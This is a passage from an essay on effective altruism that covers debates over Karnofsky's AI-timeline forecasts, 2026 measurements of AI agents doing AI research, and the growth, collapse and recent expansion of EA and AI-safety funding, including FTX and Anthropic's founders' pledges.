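The forecasting method that Karnofsky relied on most also drew the most technical criticism. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, attacked it in a long essay on LessWrong. He argued that the computation used by brains or by evolution is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, because engineers will build it by a different method. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used such a comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky himself expected AI well before 2050, and did not think it was further away than Cotra's forecast implied.

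Karnofsky (2021) had already conceded much of this two weeks earlier in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on enormous tasks. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become broader, helped by new data, investment and better designs. He also agreed that computing power was probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner than the method implied.

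Karnofsky valued Cotra's work because it limited what a reasonable person could believe. She projected that by 2060 companies will be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and researchers will have had 40 years to solve everything else. He could therefore sympathise only with probabilities from 25% to 75% for that date. His range was 10% to 50% for 2036 and one third to 90% for 2100.

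This is a good answer to the charge that the method cannot pick out a year. But the calculation supports only the lower limit of each range. Plentiful computing is a reason not to put the probability for 2060 very low. Karnofsky kept the probability for 2036 below 50% mostly because he judged that too many uncertain things would have to work out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, challenged this point in the comments. He said he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. He thought the sceptics were the ones relying on many assumptions: that no new paradigm would appear, that nobody would find a way to break hard tasks into easy ones, and that AI would not speed up AI research. Karnofsky replied that someone in 1970 or 1990 could also have listed several possible routes to powerful AI, and would have been wrong. He added that GPT-3, OpenAI's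 language model from 2020, was within a factor of 1,000 of the size of a human brain, yet after more than a year nobody seemed to have got it to do economically relevant work much as a human would. Kokotajlo granted that he might have been just as excited in 2006, but thought there were now several plausible routes where there had been none. He also asked Karnofsky when his scepticism would end, since some steps will always look uncertain until powerful AI has arrived.

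In 2022 two Forum users, Simon and Vasco, deliberately looked for faults in Karnofsky's forecasts in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. They fitted probability curves to the three numerical reports and compared them with his figures. The curves gave 8–25% for 2036, 11–42% for 2060 and 18–80% for 2100. His 50% for 2060 is above the range, but they judged it reasonable because the survey and the biological anchors, which they thought deserved more weight, both gave about 50%. They asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and to say how much weight he gave each source.

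Their own weights were 65% for biological anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for semi-informative priors. They based these on how narrow each fitted curve was, so a more confident forecast got more weight whether or not it was right. Cotra was not very confident, though. Her best guess for 2036 was 18%, but she thought anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible. The exercise shows that Karnofsky read the reports fairly, but not that the reports were correct, and six of the nine pieces in his summary table came from Open Philanthropy.

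Simon and Vasco also recorded that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2055 in September 2021, when Karnofsky published his summary of the forecasts, to 2040 by the end of May 2022.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The forecasts for 2036 can't be scored yet, but AI companies now measure how much of their own research AI can do, which is the part of PASTA that would close the loop first. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of its coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running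 of finished models. The heaviest users among the researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. On a small scale, the agents are beginning to restore the broken link in Karnofsky's loop, the turning of resources into research.

The loop has not yet sped up Google's research much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

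OpenAI's and Google's findings conflict less than they seem to. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The true gain is probably smaller, because the 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, and someone still has to check the results. Karnofsky's definition requires AI to do essentially all the human work because any slow step left to people would limit the whole process.

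Research outside the AI companies has not reached that point either. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

PASTA does not exist yet, and Karnofsky's 2036 deadline is still almost ten years away. In his reply to Kokotajlo, he doubted a probability above 50% partly because nobody could get GPT-3 to do useful work the way a person does. That reason is much less convincing now, because five years later agents complete nearly half of the afternoon-long research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. His estimate of at least 10% by 2036, which many readers found wild in 2021, now looks cautious.

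Karnofsky has since left Open Philanthropy, and in early 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety policies. He had ties to the company's leaders before he took the job. In the acknowledgements to the series, he named Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the main sources of his thinking, and thanked his own wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, for reading the earliest drafts.

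## The growth in funding and what became of it

While Karnofsky was explaining why AI deserved so much of the movement's money, Benjamin Todd, chief executive of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, was trying to work out whether EA was shorter of money or of people. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), published that July, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. These figures count wealth that donors seemed likely to give away eventually. The movement was giving about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total.

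| Donors | $ billions | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who financed Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated $25 billion |
| The founders of FTX | 16.5 | Mainly Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated $16.2 billion |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | Present value of about $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Rough guess |
| Members of Founders Pledge, mostly entrepreneurs | 0.8 | A quarter of the $3.1 billion they had pledged |
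| Members of Giving What We Can | 0.5 | A fifth of the $2.3 billion they had pledged |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did not exist in 2015. Its main founder, Bankman-Fried, met people from EA as a student in 2012 and heard the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

Todd made most of the estimates off the top of his head and did not check them with the donors. He wrote that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. In a talk later that year, which became 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his figures could vary by a factor of five either way, which would put the total anywhere from $9 billion to $230 billion. He also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it, and that its founders could not sell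 much of their stake without crashing the price. He advised EA investors to buy different assets from the ones EA's biggest donors held.

### The overhang

Todd believed that EA had a funding overhang, meaning more committed money than the available people and projects could use well. To illustrate this, he assumed that the money could earn 2% a year forever, that donors would employ 30% of the movement's active members, and that each employee would cost $100,000. He called the numbers "semi-made-up". The last row below repeats his calculation without the FTX founders' $16.5 billion.

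| | Committed funds | Yearly income | Cost of staff | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, with 2,500 members | $10 billion | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021, with 7,500 members | $50 billion | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| 2021 without FTX | $33.5 billion | $670 million | $225 million | $445 million |

The overhang did not depend on FTX, since the surplus without it is still more than three times the 2015 figure. Other assumptions matter as much. The calculation counts only staff costs, although much EA spending goes on things like malaria nets. If an employee costs $200,000, the surplus without FTX falls to $220 million, and at $9 billion, the bottom of Todd's wider range, there is no surplus. The calculation also combines all causes, whereas Todd thought the overhang was mainly in longtermist work and movement building, and less obvious in global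 health.

He concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them, or judge which ones to fund. He would usually have preferred one more such person to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million.

### How much went to AI

Very little of this wealth was reaching AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, Todd estimated that AI received about $40 million of the $416 million that EA donors gave in 2019, while global health received $185 million. AI had a larger share of the people, about 18% of the most engaged members. Valuing each person's work at $100,000 a year, Todd put AI's share of money and labour combined at 13%. Participants at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders thought 28% would be ideal, which would have required about $100 million more a year.

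Todd acknowledged that the meeting included an unusual number of staff from longtermist organisations. One commenter thought $400,000 was a more realistic value for a year's work, but using that figure would raise AI's share only to about 16%. In 2024, a reader objected that using leaders' opinions as the ideal "hasn't really aged well".

The largest gifts to AI safety organisations in 2021 came from cryptocurrency. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than EA donors gave to all causes in 2019. The overview leaves this gift out of its yearly totals.

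Open Philanthropy's grants were smaller and steadier. In 2021 it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and in the autumn it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, the kind of AI behind GPT-3. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for individuals and new projects, had made 27 grants worth $1.65 million since November, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). It was asking another funder for $1–1.5 million to fill a gap in its budget. The movement had $46 billion in committed funds, but most of that was shares the donors had not yet sold, so one of its funds could still be short of money.

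### The call for megaprojects

Todd commented under the Forum copy of the first 80,000 Hours post that he especially wanted to find people who could run "megaprojects" spending over $100 million a year, rather than more nonprofits spending $1–10 million. Forum users suggested building secure computers from the chip up, taking over private prisons in the United States, and replacing the nuclear-policy grants that the MacArthur Foundation was ending.

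A user called Khorton replied in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* that few EA charities could spend so much. A charity that spends half its budget on staff, at $200,000 each, needs 250 employees to spend $100 million. GiveWell, one of the largest EA organisations, spent about $6 million on its own work in 2020, while the Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million because it delivered nets. Khorton therefore advised people who wanted to run something huge to learn how to manage contracts and supply chains.

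Todd agreed that large physical projects needed different skills, but said that founders should maximise cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale. A research group spending $10 million might do as much good as a physical project spending $100 million. Another commenter pointed out that 19 American universities each spend over $1 billion a year on research, and Khorton accepted that some research organisations do grow very large. But universities, unlike many EA organisations at the time, do not need staff who know EA thinking in detail, so their size is weak evidence of how quickly an EA research group could grow. Several people also doubted that money was plentiful in practice. One wrote that founders behave as if money is scarce because they find it hard to get.

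Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, posted in July 2021, he wrote that he and his colleagues had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants. He estimated that the world had only a few thousand people who were mainly longtermists, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the US, and few of them knew anything about AI policy. Open Philanthropy could pay other experts, and mostly did, but it did not know what to ask them for. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser found little agreement even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Research might have settled such questions, but it was hard to define projects that people without a longtermist outlook could usefully do.

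Uncertainty about which policies would help explains the funding overhang better than a shortage of people to hire does. A funder that cannot tell whether a policy would help or harm has good reason to leave its money invested, even if it has many capable applicants.

### Criticising the people who pay

If a few donors hold most of the money, researchers may also hesitate to disagree with them. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach, the dominant way of studying existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, the Forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, which had gone through 28 versions. She wanted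 the movement to break up its big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistleblowers and give members some control over how funders distribute money.

Several funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, the philosopher who had doubted that this century was the most influential, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to pay for serious criticism of EA and longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that such a paper would not count against anyone, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned Cremer did not speak for the organization. But one reader thought the paper was poorly argued, especially because it ignored replies to its objections, and said that funders are entitled to stop paying for bad arguments. Others replied that funders find it hard to tell a bad argument from one they dislike.

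Cremer admitted she did not know whether the fears were justified, and her post names no grant that a funder refused or withdrew. But fear alone can discourage criticism. People had thanked her in private for saying what they would not, and one commenter stayed anonymous because they thought open dissent would "probably destroy any prospects" of an EA job or grant. The funders' promises may have reassured some of these people, but a researcher who isn't told why an application failed can't check whether the funder kept its word.

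Cremer's remedy is harder to defend than her diagnosis. A later Forum post, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, rejected community control. One commenter disagreed, arguing that some people had gone to earn money on the understanding that others would do the direct work, so those others had a real claim on the money. They may have a moral claim on a donor who accepted that bargain, but they have no way to enforce it. More independent funders would address much of Cremer's concern without anyone giving up control of their own money.

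### FTX

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and for a few months it was a large new funder. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August. The grants included $5 million for an AI research assistant called Elicit and $250,000 for a new round of the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky had used. FTX executives also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic.

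Some Forum users worried about how freely the movement was now spending. They thought free retreats, flights and books for students might look extravagant to outsiders and attract people who cared more about the money than the work. Few people seem to have worried that the money would disappear. As late as July 2022, in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, Ugarte changed some of Todd's figures but thought his total was about right.

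FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had passed customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Todd had considered the risk of a crash or a competitor, but not fraud, and the founders' fortune fell by far more than 80%. Charities can prepare for a donor becoming poorer, but they were much less prepared to return money they already had, as the bankruptcy process required for many donations made after 11 August. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) described "intense soul-searching" about the movement's future.

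By Todd's table, EA lost 36% of its committed funds in the collapse, though people commonly said afterwards that it had lost almost half. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* objected that his figures left out sympathetic donors such as the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of $67.3 billion. The objection is fair for malaria but not for alignment research, which the foundation's health programme does not fund.

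Even without FTX's money, Todd's figures left a surplus of $445 million a year, yet in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had a shortfall of about $450,000 a month. Open Philanthropy still had billions, but only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, hardly more than the whole movement had spent in 2019. A shortage of people to judge projects limited funding, much as Todd had described in 2021.

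Whether EA giving as a whole shrank after 2022 depends on which donors one counts. The first version of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found a steady decline. Its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders and for grants missing from Open Philanthropy's public database. AI's share of giving had risen in any case.

### A billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since rapidly increased its AI grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. A count based on its published grants gives about $400 million for 2025, probably because it uses a different definition of AI safety.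 Other funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation may together add about $600 million in 2026.

Funding for AI has not simply come at the expense of other causes. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Todd had expected it to reach that level "fairly soon", and in 2021 forecasters on Metaculus predicted it would do so by 2030.

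The grants now come close to what Todd meant by megaprojects. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, will get over $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Redwood's and Epoch's grants come to about $35 million and $23 million a year, so Khorton's doubts about $100 million a year still hold for them. But part of the money will buy computing power, which Khorton did not include when adding up salaries and desks.

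Coefficient Giving has also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still names staff time as its main constraint.

### Anthropic's shareholders

A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at that valuation, more than twice Todd's total for the whole movement. At his rate of 2% a year, they would yield $2.2 billion annually, about ten times the cost of all the staff in his 2021 example.

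But the pledge is not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from Anthropic's description of it. Separately, the company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic will match with roughly $53 billion more. Excluding the founders' pledge, these commitments were worth about $156 billion when the shares stood near $95, and $144 billion two trading days later. The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in late October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). As with the FTX stake, nearly all of this wealth depends on the price of one company, though Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded.

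The money also shouldn't all be counted as EA money, because nobody knows what the founders and employees will support. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts that two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were discussing which charities do the most good when they were still doctoral students. But Anthropic's recent gifts include money for a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme in San Francisco. Cremer's concern will apply more strongly to any of the money that does reach AI safety, because a research group that depends on gifts from Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to hesitate before criticising Anthropic or recommending a law that would lower its share price.

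Coefficient Giving is already enlarging the organisations it supports so that they can use new money well when it comes. The organisations have some time to prepare, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to keep most of theirs until November 2027.
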